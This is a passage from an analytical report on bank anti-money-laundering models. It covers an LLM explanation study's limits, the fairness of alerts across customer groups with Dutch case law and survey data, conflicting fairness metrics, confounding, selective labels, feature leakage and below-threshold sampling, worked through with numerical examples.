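Retrieval accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy and citations. Without evidence, the language model had a lower F1 score than a conventional network model, which reached 0.56; with evidence, it scored somewhat higher. The counterfactual checks made the most difference to faithfulness, but in about a quarter of cases the full system still did not respond properly when a key piece of evidence was removed. At a bank with 10,000 alerts a month, a 3% error rate would put a wrong figure in about 300 files if each error fell in a different file.

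The results come from artificial evidence. The researchers wrote the policy documents and generated the notes on past cases from the data, whereas a real bank's notes are incomplete and sometimes contradict each other. No analysts took part, so it is unknown whether the explanations would improve their decisions. The system explains its own recommendation, not the score of the bank's existing model, which the bank would still have to explain to validators and supervisors. Running the language model several times per alert is expensive, so the researchers suggest keeping the full procedure for the riskiest or most ambiguous alerts. They also recommend restricting access to the counterfactuals, because these would show a launderer which changes would have avoided an alert.

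## Testing whether a model treats groups of customers unfairly

The bank has to compare groups of customers to find out whether it flags people of the café owner's nationality more often than others, and whether it has good reason to. An explanation of her alert can only show the analyst what raised her own score, in this case cash deposits. Comparing groups is difficult because the usual measures of fairness conflict with each other and a small group contains too few launderers to support firm conclusions.

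### Where unequal treatment comes from

The Dutch Banking Association traces bias in monitoring models to historical data, real differences between populations, features that act as proxies, and developers' design choices.

Historical data are a problem because banks have labels only for customers they investigated. Suppose a bank has 10,000 native-born customers and 10,000 foreign-born ones, with 20 launderers in each group. Analysts investigate a random 10% of the native-born customers and 20% of the foreign-born ones, and recognise every launderer they investigate. On average, they find two native-born launderers and four foreign-born ones. If the bank treats everyone else as innocent, a model trained on these labels will learn that foreign-born customers are twice as risky. It will then raise more alerts on them, analysts will find more launderers among them, and the next model will learn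 an even larger difference.

Researchers also treat people nobody has investigated as innocent. One study that Jensen and Iosifidis review used data on 335 suppliers to a company on trial for money laundering. Investigators had identified 23 of them as colluders, and the researchers treated the other 312 as innocent. They did so deliberately because they expected hidden colluders to show up as the model's errors, a safeguard that a bank lacks if it makes the same assumption by default.

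Some differences between groups are real. A community that sends money through a corridor that criminals also use may include more launderers, or more people whom launderers exploit. But a bank learns about these differences mainly from its own labels, so it can't easily tell a real difference from one created by past scrutiny.

Proxies can be hard to spot because many look like ordinary signs of risk. The Dutch bank ING admitted in 2025 that it had overlooked customs such as using cash during religious holidays (DutchNews.nl, *ING apologises for discriminatory impact of anti-fraud checks*, 2025). A feature that measures sudden increases in cash could single out Muslim customers every year at the end of Ramadan, even if the bank kept no record of anyone's religion.

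Design choices include the label, the threshold and the group the model compares a customer with. A mosque's income looks erratic compared with a tennis club's but normal compared with that of other places of worship. Group size also matters. If a tenth of customers belong to a minority, a model trained to minimise its total error reduces that error far more by fitting the majority well than by fitting the minority well.

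The Dutch central bank, DNB, asked banks how they assessed the risk of discrimination in their money laundering and sanctions checks. Some looked at how much each process relied on human judgement rather than automation. In *Discriminatie Bewust Tegengaan* (2025), DNB considers this too narrow, because an algorithm can also produce indirectly discriminatory results, depending on its design and data.

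### Evidence of discrimination at Dutch banks

The Netherlands has the most detailed figures, because its finance ministry has commissioned two surveys of people's experiences. The table shows the share of people in contact with a bank or payment firm in the previous two years who felt that one had discriminated against them. The figures come from the report on the second survey, *Ervaren discriminatie bij dienstverlening door banken en betaalinstellingen* (Hollander and van Werkhooven, 2025).

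| Migration background | 2024 | 2025 | 2024, including people who were unsure | 2025, including people who were unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.5% | 4.9% | 9.7% | 7.4% |
| None | 4% | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| European | 7% | 6% | 11% | 9% |
| Non-European | 14% | 9% | 21% | 16% |

People often quote a higher figure, 32%, from KPMG's *Onderzoek naar ervaren discriminatie van burgers bij de dienstverlening door banken* (2024), the report on the first survey. That figure covers people with a "non-Western" background and includes those who were unsure. When Hollander and van Werkhooven reweighted the same answers, the figure for this group fell to 24%, and in 2025 it was 19%. Comparing the old 32% with the new 16% would therefore greatly exaggerate the improvement.

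The surveys measure what people experienced, which may differ from what a court would find. They also cover mortgages, loans and general advice. In 2025 only 13% of those who reported or suspected discrimination said it happened when the bank asked about a payment, and they blamed their age or finances more often than their background. But excessive checking was the behaviour they complained about most in both years. The surveys give good reason to test monitoring models, but they can't show how much of the problem those models cause.

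The consequences for religious groups and charities can be severe. Experts and citizens told KPMG that payment firms regularly held up donations to mosques, especially during Ramadan, and that Muslims were increasingly reluctant to give because they feared being blacklisted. Religious foundations and charities had trouble opening business accounts. Several migrant churches were advised to put native Dutch people on their boards. One organisation did so on paper and got its account. This evidence comes from interviews, so it does not show how many accounts banks refused or closed.

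An organisation without a bank account has to handle cash, which banks treat as a sign of laundering. A bank that refuses an organisation an account can therefore create the behaviour that a model would later score as risky.

At least one bank's policy openly excluded a group of customers. The EU Fundamental Rights Agency's *Database 2012-2024 on anti-Muslim hatred* lists a 2020 case about a man who wanted to open a business account with the online bank bunq. According to KPMG, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that bunq discriminated on grounds of religion by not offering business accounts to religious organisations.

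By 2025, most of the 26 banks that DNB surveyed had assessed the risk of discrimination in their money-laundering and sanctions checks, but just under half had taken no measures as a result. The measures banks did take were mostly better communication, staff training and new wording in their policies. DNB points out that better communication does not address discrimination that arises before the bank contacts the customer, which is the stage at which a model operates. DNB found that indirect discrimination was the most widespread weakness and the hardest to fix.

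### Errors in matching names

The clearest rulings concern software that compares names with sanctions lists. PONT Data&Privacy's *ING discriminates against two customers by blocking and verifying payments* (2024) describes two cases in which the Institute ruled against ING in July 2024. One customer had transferred €100 to his own ING account and mentioned his brother's Arabic-sounding surname in the description. ING blocked the payment and asked for the brother's full name, address and date of birth, and did the same the next time. In the other case, ING blocked several payments by a woman whose husband had a non-Dutch surname, and repeatedly asked her for the same information about him.

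The software looked for parts of listed names and allowed for typing errors. This loose matching is necessary because one Arabic or Russian name can have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, but the errors fall almost entirely on people with certain names. In *Sanctiecontroles*, the law professor Emanuel van Praag (2024) observes that nobody called Piet Jansen is on the list, while people called Amir Abdullah are. Men called Piet Jansen therefore get their money without delay, but if 500 men called Amir Abdullah receive payments through a bank and one of them is under sanctions, 499 of the 500 matches are false.

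Banks can resolve most false matches among their own customers by comparing dates of birth, without the customers noticing. They can't do this when the payee banks elsewhere, so they hold the money and question the payer. A simple improvement is to record the answer, because once a customer has shown that a payee, such as her husband, is not the man on the list, asking again adds nothing to detection.

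The Institute called this indirect discrimination, in which a neutral method mainly affects people of one origin. It accepted that ING's aim was legitimate and its method suitable. Van Praag finds this generous, since ING had no figures on how many payments it had rightly stopped and so could not show that the method worked. ING lost because it could not show that the benefit was proportionate to the harm, and because it had refused to explain itself to the customers. The Institute's rulings are not binding, but by its own count about 80% of the organisations it finds to have discriminated take action.

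A month later the Institute ruled against ASN Bank, which had returned a payment that a customer sent to his sister in Gaza for arthritis medicine. DutchNews.nl's *Bank discriminated against client by refusing Gaza payment* (2024) reports that ASN never told him why, despite repeated requests, and that this led the Institute to suspect racial discrimination. A bank that can't explain a decision may therefore have trouble defending it, even if the reason was lawful.

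These cases concern sanctions, where a bank must avoid even a single prohibited payment. DNB notes that sanctions law leaves banks less room for a risk-based approach than anti-laundering law does. If ING could not justify its false matches under the stricter sanctions rules, a similar imbalance in transaction monitoring will be harder to justify. Name matching also affects anti-laundering models when a bank searches for negative news about its customers and uses the hits as a feature.

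### Four measures of fairness

The following measures compare groups A and B. P(alert | innocent, A) means the probability that an innocent customer in group A triggers an alert.

| Measure | Condition |
|---|---|
| Alert-rate parity | P(alert \| A) = P(alert \| B) |
| False positive rate parity | P(alert \| innocent, A) = P(alert \| innocent, B) |
| Equalised odds | False positive rate parity, and P(alert \| launderer, A) = P(alert \| launderer, B) |
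| Equal precision | P(launderer \| alert, A) = P(launderer \| alert, B) |

Alert-rate parity needs no labels, so any bank that knows who belongs to each group can calculate it. False positive rate parity means that innocent people, who are harmed by wrong alerts, are equally likely to be flagged in both groups. Equalised odds also requires equal recall, meaning the model is equally good at catching launderers in both groups. Equal precision means that an alert is equally likely to be correct for both groups.

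Suppose group A has 90,000 customers, of whom 0.1% launder money, and group B has 10,000, of whom 0.2% do. The model has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Launderers | 90 | 20 |
| Launderers flagged | 72 | 16 |
| Innocent customers flagged | 899 | 100 |
| Alert rate | 1.08% | 1.16% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
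| Precision | 7.4% | 13.8% |

The model satisfies equalised odds exactly and comes close to alert-rate parity, but it fails equal precision by a wide margin. For each launderer it catches, it flags about 12 innocent people for review in group A and about six in group B. Customers in group A could rightly complain that the bank suspects them on weaker grounds, although an innocent person runs the same risk of an alert in either group.

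### Why the measures conflict

Better engineering would not settle their argument, because the measures are linked by arithmetic:

false positive rate = recall × [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision]

If recall and precision are the same in both groups but the base rates differ, the false positive rates must also differ. The only exceptions are a model that never flags an innocent person and one that never catches a launderer. To lower group B's precision to 7.4% while still catching 16 launderers, the bank would have to flag about 200 innocent customers in that group instead of 100. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this rule in 2017, in work on scores that American courts used to predict reoffending.

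Alert-rate parity also conflicts with equalised odds, but only slightly when launderers are rare. If recall and false positive rates are equal, the gap in alert rates is:

gap = (recall − false positive rate) × difference in base rates

In the example this is 0.79 × 0.1 percentage points, or about 0.08 points. Nearly all alerts are false in both groups, so doubling the number of launderers hardly changes the total number of alerts.

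This is useful when a bank defends a large gap in alert rates. Suppose the model flagged 3.24% of group B, three times the rate for group A. The false positive rates would be equal only if about 2.8% of group B were launderers, 28 times the share in group A. A threefold gap therefore nearly always means that the model flags innocent people in one group far more often. The bank may have a justification for this, but it can't simply say that the model is catching more criminals.

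The Dutch Banking Association advises banks to justify their choice of fairness measure and agree it with their legal, privacy and business staff. For a model that raises alerts, the false positive rate seems the best starting point, because it measures the harm to innocent customers and a bank can estimate it well. Almost all customers are innocent, so the few undetected launderers barely affect the estimate. Precision is a useful second check. If alerts on group B are correct less often than alerts on group A, the bank is probably suspecting group B on weaker evidence. Equal precision is less reassuring, because analysts who expect to find laundering in a group may report more of its members. The bank should choose its measures before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick one that it passes.

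Fairness tests of a triage model must also cover the rules that generate its alerts. Suppose a bank's rules flag 1% of innocent customers in group A and 3% in group B, and a triage model then closes 80% of the false alerts in each group. Tested alone, the model looks fair, but analysts still investigate 0.2% of innocent customers in group A and 0.6% in group B. The Dutch Banking Association says banks can measure fairness both for single models and for their monitoring as a whole.

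### How little a small group proves

In the example, the model caught 16 of the 20 launderers in group B, a recall of 80%. With so few cases, chance can strongly affect this figure. The 95% confidence interval, calculated by Wilson's method, runs from about 58% to 92%, so the model might really miss two in five launderers in group B, or fewer than one in ten. For group A, where it caught 72 of 90, the interval is about 71% to 87%. Although recall is equal in the data, the true recall could be much higher in either group.

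A bank would need about 290 known launderers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a recall of 80% in one group and 70% in the other. If 0.2% of customers are launderers, each group would need about 145,000 customers, and the bank would have to know about every launderer among them. Combining several years of data helps if the model and the customers have not changed much.

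The false positive rate can be estimated much more precisely than recall. With 100 false alerts among 9,980 innocent customers in group B, the interval is about 0.8% to 1.2%. A bank can rule out chance as the explanation for false positive rates of 3% in group B and 1% in group A, but not for recalls of 70% and 80%. A fairness report that puts both comparisons in the same table without intervals will mislead its readers.

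Chance alone can make a model look unfair. A bank that compares 50 nationalities at the usual 5% significance level should expect two or three apparent differences even if the model treats everyone alike. The bank can set a stricter level or check whether the same nationalities stand out in the next year's data.

### Testing without the protected attribute

Banks record customers' nationality and date of birth when identifying them, so they can test directly whether a model treats customers differently by nationality or age. They usually have no data on ethnicity or religion. European law restricts the use of such data even for testing, though the Dutch Banking Association reads the AMLR as allowing it where necessary and with strict safeguards.

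One way around this is to estimate group membership from surnames and addresses, as American lenders and regulators have long done. Suppose 40% of people with a customer's surname belong to a certain ethnic group. Also suppose that three in every 1,000 members of that group live in her postcode, compared with one in every 1,000 other people. Her address triples the odds that she belongs to the group, from 40:60 to 120:60, which makes the probability 67%. The bank counts her as 0.67 of a member and 0.33 of a non-member, and divides her alerts between the two groups in the same proportions.

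The method usually makes gaps look smaller than they are. Suppose the bank flags 3% of the group and 1% of everyone else, and sorts customers into two lists, one with 80% group members and the other with 10%. The alert rates on the lists will be 2.6% and 1.2%, so a threefold gap looks roughly twofold. The method can also overstate a gap. If the model reacts to the postcode itself, everyone who lives there will have more alerts, and the method will attribute some of the excess to ethnicity.

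In Europe, an estimate of someone's ethnicity is probably itself special-category data. It would be safer for a national statistics office to link the bank's alerts to its own population records and return only totals for each group, so that no one at the bank would learn any customer's background. The Dutch Banking Association also suggests that banks without labels compare their results with national statistics.

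Paired tests don't need personal data. The bank copies a set of realistic payments, changes only the name, country or description, and counts how many copies trigger an alert. If "gift for Mohammed" triggers an alert and "gift for Martin" does not, the name caused the difference. This works well for name matching, where the bank can also insert misspelt names from the sanctions list to check that a more lenient setting still catches them. But changing one field can't reveal whether another field acts as a proxy for a customer's group. For example, a model that ignores names could still flag a group more often because of cash transactions around its holidays.

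A bank could also ask a random sample of customers about their background and compare the answers with their alert histories, although people who feel mistreated may be more likely to respond. Complaints cost less to gather. AFM's *Tegengaan van discriminatie door banken* (2026), from the Dutch markets authority, includes the expectation that firms collect complaints and other signals to prevent discrimination. A bank can use these to decide where to look, but not to measure a gap between groups, because customers do not know about most alerts.

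### Correcting the data and the features

The least controversial remedy is to correct a feature that measures the wrong thing. A bank could compare a mosque's cash deposits during Ramadan with its deposits in earlier Ramadans, or measure a family's transfers abroad relative to its income instead of counting the transfers. This may also improve detection, because a launderer who copies a charity's seasonal pattern would still stand out if the amounts had grown from year to year. The legal risk is low if the bank applies the same method to Christmas collections at churches.

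Removing a proxy is less precise. If the model can reconstruct nationality from transfers, language and place of birth, dropping nationality will have little effect on either detection or fairness. Dropping transfers abroad as well would narrow the gap between groups further, but the model would miss much international laundering. A bank also can't ignore countries that the law requires it to treat as high-risk.

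Reweighting changes how much each past case counts in training. In the worked example, group B makes up 10% of customers but 20 of the 110 known launderers. If laundering were unrelated to group, group B would have 11. One common method gives each launderer in group B a weight of 11/20, or 0.55, and each one in group A a weight of 99/90, or 1.1. The model then learns as if both groups had the same base rate. This is the right correction if the bank found more launderers in group B only because it investigated that group more. If the difference is real, the bank is discounting valid evidence of laundering in group B by 45%.

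To find out which it is, the bank could investigate random samples from both groups. Sampling from all customers would not work, because 1,000 investigations would find only one or two launderers. Sampling from alerts that rules have already raised, of which around 3% may be true, could give a usable answer after a few thousand reviews. This would take analysts' time and subject some innocent people to unnecessary questions, though the bank would at least have chosen them without regard to their background.

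### Changing the training or the threshold

The Dutch Banking Association describes several techniques that act on the model itself. The legal risk of these techniques depends largely on whether the bank needs the protected attribute only to train the model or also to score customers. If it is also needed for scoring, two people who behave identically can get different results because of their origin.

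| Technique | How it works | Legal risk | Cost in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | A second model tries to guess the protected attribute from the first model's output, and training penalises the first when the guess succeeds | Moderate: the bank must justify using the attribute in training | Low if the groups are equally risky, higher if they are not |
| Equalised odds loss | Training penalises differences in recall and false positive rate | Moderate, for the same reason | Unpredictable in small groups, where recall is mostly noise |
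| Subgroup calibration | The bank adjusts scores so that 0.7 means the same risk in every group | High if the adjustment uses the attribute when scoring | Usually small; may widen gaps in false positive rates |
| Reject option classification | In borderline cases, the system picks the outcome that reduces the gap | High, because the attribute affects individual outcomes | Limited to borderline cases |

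Setting a separate threshold for each group is the most direct remedy, but it carries the most legal risk. Suppose the model flags 3% of innocent customers in group B, or about 300 people. The bank raises the threshold for that group until the rate is 1%, which spares about 200 of them. If recall falls from 80% to 65% as a result, the bank misses three more of the 20 launderers. The bank would also be treating customers in group A more strictly than customers in group B with the same score, and as the Institute explained in the ING cases, the law almost always prohibits direct discrimination. The American ban on disparate treatment creates the same obstacle. Launderers might also learn which accounts the bank watches less closely and recruit their owners.

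A better option is to train several models and compare them. Suppose one has a recall of 80% and flags 3% of innocent customers in group B, while another has a recall of 79% and flags 1.5%. With 20 known launderers in the group, the bank can't tell these recalls apart, but it can be confident about the difference in false positives, so it should choose the second model. The protected attribute isn't used to score anyone, and the bank has a record of looking for a less harmful method, which ING lacked.

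### Whether lawful risk indicators justify the gap

Banks often answer that uneven alerts reflect the law. In NL Times' *Ethnically diverse clients face more checks at Dutch banks*, Van der Laan, speaking for the banks, says that the European Commission and FATF decide which countries are high-risk and that the checks do not consider ethnicity or religion. In the same article, Rabin Baldewsingh, the Dutch national coordinator against discrimination and racism, replies that a practice can discriminate unintentionally, although he holds the anti-laundering law partly responsible.

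Members of the governing VVD party put the banks' case more carefully in questions published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. They argue that risk-based checks, by definition, do not treat all customers the same way, and that what matters is whether the differences rest on well-founded risk indicators or on prohibited distinctions based on personal characteristics.

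A legal list of high-risk countries gives a bank a reason to look at a payment, but it does not specify how heavily a model should weigh the country, how many alerts should follow or how often the bank should question the same person. The bank makes these choices itself, so it should be able to defend them. DNB refers banks to a framework from the Institute for Human Rights, with one test for the criteria in a risk profile and another for their justification. DNB also found that some banks wrongly assumed that excluding customers on anti-laundering grounds could never be discriminatory.

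A bank needs figures to justify an indicator. Suppose the model raises 300 alerts on group B, half of them because of transfers to one country. If analysts report three of those 150 cases and 15 of the other 150, the country feature has a precision of 2%, against 10% for the rest. The bank would struggle to show that it needs the feature at its present weight. If the two percentages were reversed, it would have a strong defence, although it would still have to check that analysts were not reporting people *because* of the country. Comparing rates can't show how much of a gap between groups comes from such a feature and how much would remain without it, because that is a causal question.

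Van Praag defends the banks on one point. ING told the Institute that it had to check so many payments because DNB would penalise it for letting through one it should have stopped. He argues that the Dutch legislature and DNB have demanded almost zero risk, which European law does not require, and then criticised banks for the result. For instant payments, EU law requires banks to screen their own customers at least daily but does not require them to screen the recipient. He would have banks check recipients only where there is a real risk, and accept that a small sum occasionally gets through.

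His argument is persuasive for sanctions but weaker for laundering, where the law already requires banks to concentrate on the highest risks. In March 2026 the Dutch Court of Audit urged ministers to focus checks on high-risk cases and cut unnecessary monitoring, as DutchNews.nl (2026) reports. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de minister van Financiën* (2025), a letter from the finance minister to parliament, describes plans for an industry standard to clarify the rules on discrimination and risk indicators. The standard would be most useful if it required banks to record, for each indicator, how many launderers it helps to find and how many innocent people it puts under review.

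## Finding and controlling confounding

When a bank finds that its model flags one group of customers more often than another, it has to work out why. The model may be responding to the group itself or to behaviour that is more common in it, or the bank may have investigated the group more in the past. These causes can produce the same alert rates but need different remedies. Confounding, in which a common cause makes two things appear related, also affects features unrelated to protected groups. Adjusting for the wrong variable can make the bank's estimates less accurate.

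### Duties that imply a check for confounding

Neither the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) nor Article 76 of the AMLR mentions confounding. Banks have to infer from broader requirements that they have a duty to look for it.

The American agencies' description of validation comes closest to addressing confounding. Validators should assess a model's "conceptual soundness", which includes its assumptions and the selection of its data. Developers may test the model on data from a later period, or compare it with versions built on other assumptions. Once the model is in use, the bank should check whether it still works after changes in products, clients or the relevance of the data. Any of these checks could reveal a misleading association if the people doing them look for one.

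The guidance fits laundering detection less well where it recommends outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with what happened. A lender can see whether a borrower repays a loan, but in laundering detection the recorded outcome is usually an analyst's decision about a customer the bank chose to investigate. A model that has copied the analysts' habits will therefore do well in the comparison.

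A model that has learned a misleading association could lead a bank to breach the rules on accurate decisions or discriminatory outcomes in Article 76 of the European Union's regulation. To control confounding, a bank also needs some information that is not due diligence data, such as which team investigated a case and when. If the article's restriction to due diligence data applies only to the inputs a model uses to score customers, the bank can still use this information for testing.

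### A gap that disappears among similar customers

Suppose that, in both group A and group B, a model flags 5% of customers who make many foreign transfers and 1% of other customers. In group A, 10% of customers make many foreign transfers, compared with 50% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with many foreign transfers | 10% | 50% |
| Flagged among those customers | 5% | 5% |
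| Flagged among the others | 1% | 1% |
| Flagged overall | 1.4% | 3.0% |

The model flags group B more than twice as often, but it flags customers with the same transfers at the same rate regardless of group. The entire 1.6-percentage-point gap comes from the difference in transfers between the groups. The bank can truthfully say that group membership itself does not affect the model's alerts. It still has to show that many foreign transfers are strong enough evidence of laundering to justify a fivefold alert rate.

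Now suppose the model also reacts to the group itself, and flags 6% of group B's customers with many transfers and 1.2% of the rest. Group B's overall rate rises to 3.6%, and the gap to 2.2 points. To separate the two causes, the bank can apply group B's rates to a population with group A's habits:

0.10 × 6% + 0.90 × 1.2% = 1.68%

Group A's own rate is 1.4%, so on this calculation 0.28 points of the gap, or about 13%, come directly from the group. The other 1.92 points come from the transfers.

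If the bank instead starts from group B's habits, group A's rates would give 3.0%, against 3.6% for group B, so the direct part would be 0.6 points, or 27% of the gap. Both calculations are correct. They differ because group B's rates exceed group A's by the most among customers with many transfers, and group B has more of these customers. A bank would do better to report both figures, but if it reports only one, it should say which group's habits it held constant.

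### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Foreign transfers are a mediator in this example, not a confounder, because a person's background can influence whether she sends money abroad and not the other way around. Whether a bank should adjust for a variable, by comparing only customers who are alike in it, depends on the variable's place in the causal chain.

| Variable | Position | Effect of adjusting for it |
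|---|---|---|
| Confounder | Causes both of the things compared | Removes a misleading association |
| Mediator | Lies between cause and effect | Removes the part of the effect that passes through it |
| Collider | Both of the things compared cause it | Creates a misleading association |

Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers, 10,000 of whom opened their accounts recently. Criminals like to use new accounts, so 1% of new customers launder money, compared with 0.1% of older ones. New customers are also more likely to use the bank's app: 80% of them do, compared with 20% of older customers. The 26,000 app users therefore include 98 launderers (0.38%), while the 74,000 other customers include 92 (0.12%). App users look about three times as risky, but within each group, customers who use the app are no more likely to launder money than those who don't. The confounder is account age, which causes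 both the app use and the higher risk. Adjusting for it removes the false signal.

Adjusting for a mediator can hide the unfair treatment a bank wants to find. If the variable in the first table were "an alert in the past two years" instead of "many foreign transfers", with every number unchanged, the gap would again disappear when the bank compared similar customers. But that result would not be reassuring, because customers in group B may have more past alerts only because an older system treated them unfairly. Since the numbers are the same in both cases, someone who knows how the bank produced the variable has to judge whether it is a legitimate sign of risk or a record of earlier discrimination.

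Colliders are the least familiar of the three and easy to adjust for by accident. An investigation is a typical collider, since a customer may come under investigation because she launders money or because staff scrutinise her group more closely. Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 customers, including 20 launderers. The bank investigates all the launderers, along with 1% of the innocent customers in group A and 3% in group B. Launderers then make up 17% of investigated customers in group A (20 out of 120) and 6% in group B (20 out of 319). Anyone who studied only the investigated cases would conclude that group B customers are far less likely to launder money, although the two groups are equally risky.

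A triage model trained on these cases would learn to close group B's alerts more readily. In the earlier example, extra scrutiny made foreign-born customers look riskier because the bank trained on all customers and counted those it hadn't investigated as innocent. The same unequal scrutiny can therefore bias two models at one bank in opposite directions, depending on which records they are trained on.

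Statistical tests cannot identify from the data alone which variables are confounders and which are colliders. The bank has to write down its causal assumptions, usually as a diagram with arrows, and defend them. The theory of financial crime that Govind Nair proposes in his article for INFORMS could take this form, which would give validators specific assumptions to challenge. They could ask, for example, why there is an arrow from occupation to cash deposits but none from branch to investigation.

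A confounded feature can still be useful in a model that only has to predict. In the example, app use does predict laundering, and it can substitute for account age if the bank has no record of when accounts were opened. This works as long as the labels are right, new customers keep preferring the app, and nobody treats the association as a reason for suspicion. App use is not enough when an analyst has to explain, to a customer or in a SAR, what was suspicious about the customer's behaviour.

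### Labels that exist only for investigated customers

Selective labels arise when an outcome is known only for cases that someone chose to examine. In one study of false invoices that Jensen and Iosifidis review, the researchers had data on 582,161 Chilean firms but labels for only 1,692 of them, about 0.3%. The features included information about previous audits, which a model could use to identify firms the authorities had already selected. A model can do well on the labelled firms and still fail on the rest if the labelled firms were unusual.

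Retraining does not fix the problem. Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers who make large cash deposits and 10,000 who buy a lot of cryptocurrency, and 5% of each group launder money. The bank can carry out 1,000 investigations a year. In the first year it investigates 600 cash customers and 400 crypto customers, chosen at random within each group, and finds 30 launderers among the cash customers and 20 among the crypto customers. If it counts everyone else as innocent, cash customers appear 1.5 times as risky as crypto customers.

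If the bank divides the next year's investigations in proportion to the launderers it found, it will again investigate 600 and 400, and find 30 and 20. Each year's figures will appear to confirm the last. If it instead investigates the riskiest-looking customers first, all 1,000 investigations will go to cash customers. The bank will then find 50 cash launderers and no crypto launderers, and its next model, trained on those results, will rate buying cryptocurrency as harmless.

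The bank could correct the first year's figures by giving each case a weight equal to one divided by the probability of investigation. The probability was 6% for cash customers and 4% for crypto customers:

30 ÷ 0.06 = 500 and 20 ÷ 0.04 = 500

That recovers the true number in both sets. The method works only if the probabilities are known and the cases within each set were chosen at random. Analysts normally pick the cases that look worst, so the weights would make laundering seem more common than it is. The method also fails for customers the bank never investigates. After a year with no crypto investigations, for example, the calculation for crypto customers is zero divided by zero.

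The Dutch Banking Association recommends feeding analysts' decisions back into the model, for instance by retraining it on recent alerts. It also warns that models trained on biased history can create feedback loops that make the bias worse. This risk applies to retraining on recent alerts, because the current model selected them. A bank that retrains on them alone will keep reinforcing the patterns its model already uses. The feedback the association recommends also includes outside sources, such as client complaints and reports from the financial intelligence unit, which can reveal a kind of laundering that the bank has stopped looking for.

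Nair's proposal has a similar weakness. He would measure the quality of a red flag by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the flag is among launderers than among innocent customers. If 30% of launderers and 3% of innocent customers show a flag, the ratio is 10, and the flag raises a 0.1% probability of laundering to about 1%. But if analysts open most of their cases because of that flag, nearly everyone they investigate will show it, guilty or innocent. The measured ratio will fall towards 1, and the bank may discard a good indicator. Measuring the ratio properly requires some investigations that the flag did not prompt.

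### Features that leak the investigation

Some features record the investigation instead of the behaviour that led to it. Examples are document requests, account restrictions, a raised customer risk rating and the number of times staff opened the file. These features are strongly associated with past SARs because they came after the suspicion, but they don't exist yet when the model has to score a new alert.

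Suppose 3% of a bank's past alerts led to a SAR, and staff had asked the customer for documents in 95% of those cases and 1% of the others. A triage model using only the document request would have a recall of 95% and a precision of about 75% on the past alerts, which would be a very good result for this kind of work. In use, the model would flag no alerts, because no one has yet asked the customer for documents when an alert first comes in.

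The remedy is to rebuild every feature as it stood just before the alert. This can be laborious because many systems overwrite a customer's risk rating when it changes, so the bank may know the present rating but not the one that applied on the day. Features based on ordinary customer behaviour can also include information from after the alert. If the café owner stops depositing cash after the bank questions her, a three-month total calculated at the end of the investigation will include the weeks after she stopped. The model might then learn that a sudden fall in cash deposits is suspicious.

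Information can also leak between the data used to train a model and the data used to test it. If a launderer made 20 payments and 14 of them are in the training data, the model may identify the other six from traits specific to that customer and appear to have learned a general pattern. The Dutch Banking Association therefore advises banks to keep all of a customer's payments in the same set. Testing on a later period guards against a different leak, in which the model learns from events that happened after the payments it is tested on. Doing both will probably make a bank's test results worse, but they will be more reliable.

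A developer can also remove the most important features one at a time. If performance collapses when a single field is removed, someone should find out who fills in that field and when. The same check is needed if precision drops steeply in the first weeks of live use.

### Changes of product or data system

An association produced by a confounder can disappear without warning. Suppose the bank with the popular app closes its website, and all 100,000 customers move to the app. A model that has learned to treat app users as three times as risky will now score 72,000 long-standing customers higher, although their financial behaviour has not changed. A model that used account age instead would be unaffected.

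Data systems can cause confounding as well as expose it. Suppose a bank takes over a competitor that filed SARs on 0.4% of its customers a year, while the buyer filed them on 0.1%. The competitor never recorded customers' occupations. In the combined data, a missing occupation will be a strong predictor of a SAR, because the competitor's customers have both the missing field and the higher reporting rate. A model trained on this data will give higher scores to any customer whose occupation is missing, including the buyer's original customers.

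The bank can detect this by examining each source separately. A feature that predicts SARs in the combined data, but not in either bank's own data, probably reflects the merger. The same check works for a change of computer system, a new reporting policy or a year in which the bank doubled its investigation team. The bank splits the data at the change and checks whether the association holds before and after. This doesn't work if the feature barely varies within a source. For example, every record from the competitor lacks an occupation, so the bank can't use those records to test whether a missing occupation predicts SARs.

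Banks usually watch for changes in their data with the population stability index, which the Dutch Banking Association describes as one of the most widely applied measures. It compares the share of customers in each category before and after:

index = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

If app users go from 26% of customers to 90%, the index is about 2.1, far above the 0.25 that many banks treat as a warning. The association advises banks to treat a high value as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a fault. A low value does little to rule out confounding. In the years before the website closed, the share of app users could have been stable while the model drew wrong inferences from app use every day.

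### Reviewing customers below the threshold

A bank can break the loop of selective labels only by investigating some customers its model did not select, usually called below-the-line sampling. This lets the bank estimate how much laundering the model misses and gives it a few labels that past suspicion did not influence.

Suppose a model scores 1,000,000 customers and raises 10,000 alerts, of which 800 turn out to be true cases. The bank then reviews a random 1,000 of the 990,000 customers it did not flag and finds one suspicious case. One in 1,000 implies about 990 missed cases, so:

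recall = 800 ÷ (800 + 990) ≈ 45%

This estimate rests on a single case. The exact 95% confidence interval for one case in 1,000 runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%, or from 25 to 5,500 missed cases, so recall could be anywhere from 13% to 97%. Even if the analysts had found no cases, the model could still have missed thousands. By a common rule of thumb, a sample of 1,000 with no cases is compatible with a rate of 0.3%, which would mean nearly 3,000 missed cases and a recall of 21%.

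The benefit of larger samples grows slowly. The table also shows a triage model, where the bank samples from alerts that the model closed. As in the earlier example, rules generate 10,000 alerts and the model keeps 2,210, of which 270 are true.

| What the bank samples | Cases found | Estimated cases missed | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of 990,000 unflagged customers | 1 | 990 | 45% | 13% to 97% |
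| 50,000 of 990,000 unflagged customers | 50 | 990 | 45% | 38% to 52% |
| 1,000 of 7,790 closed alerts | 4 | 31 | 90% | 77% to 97% |

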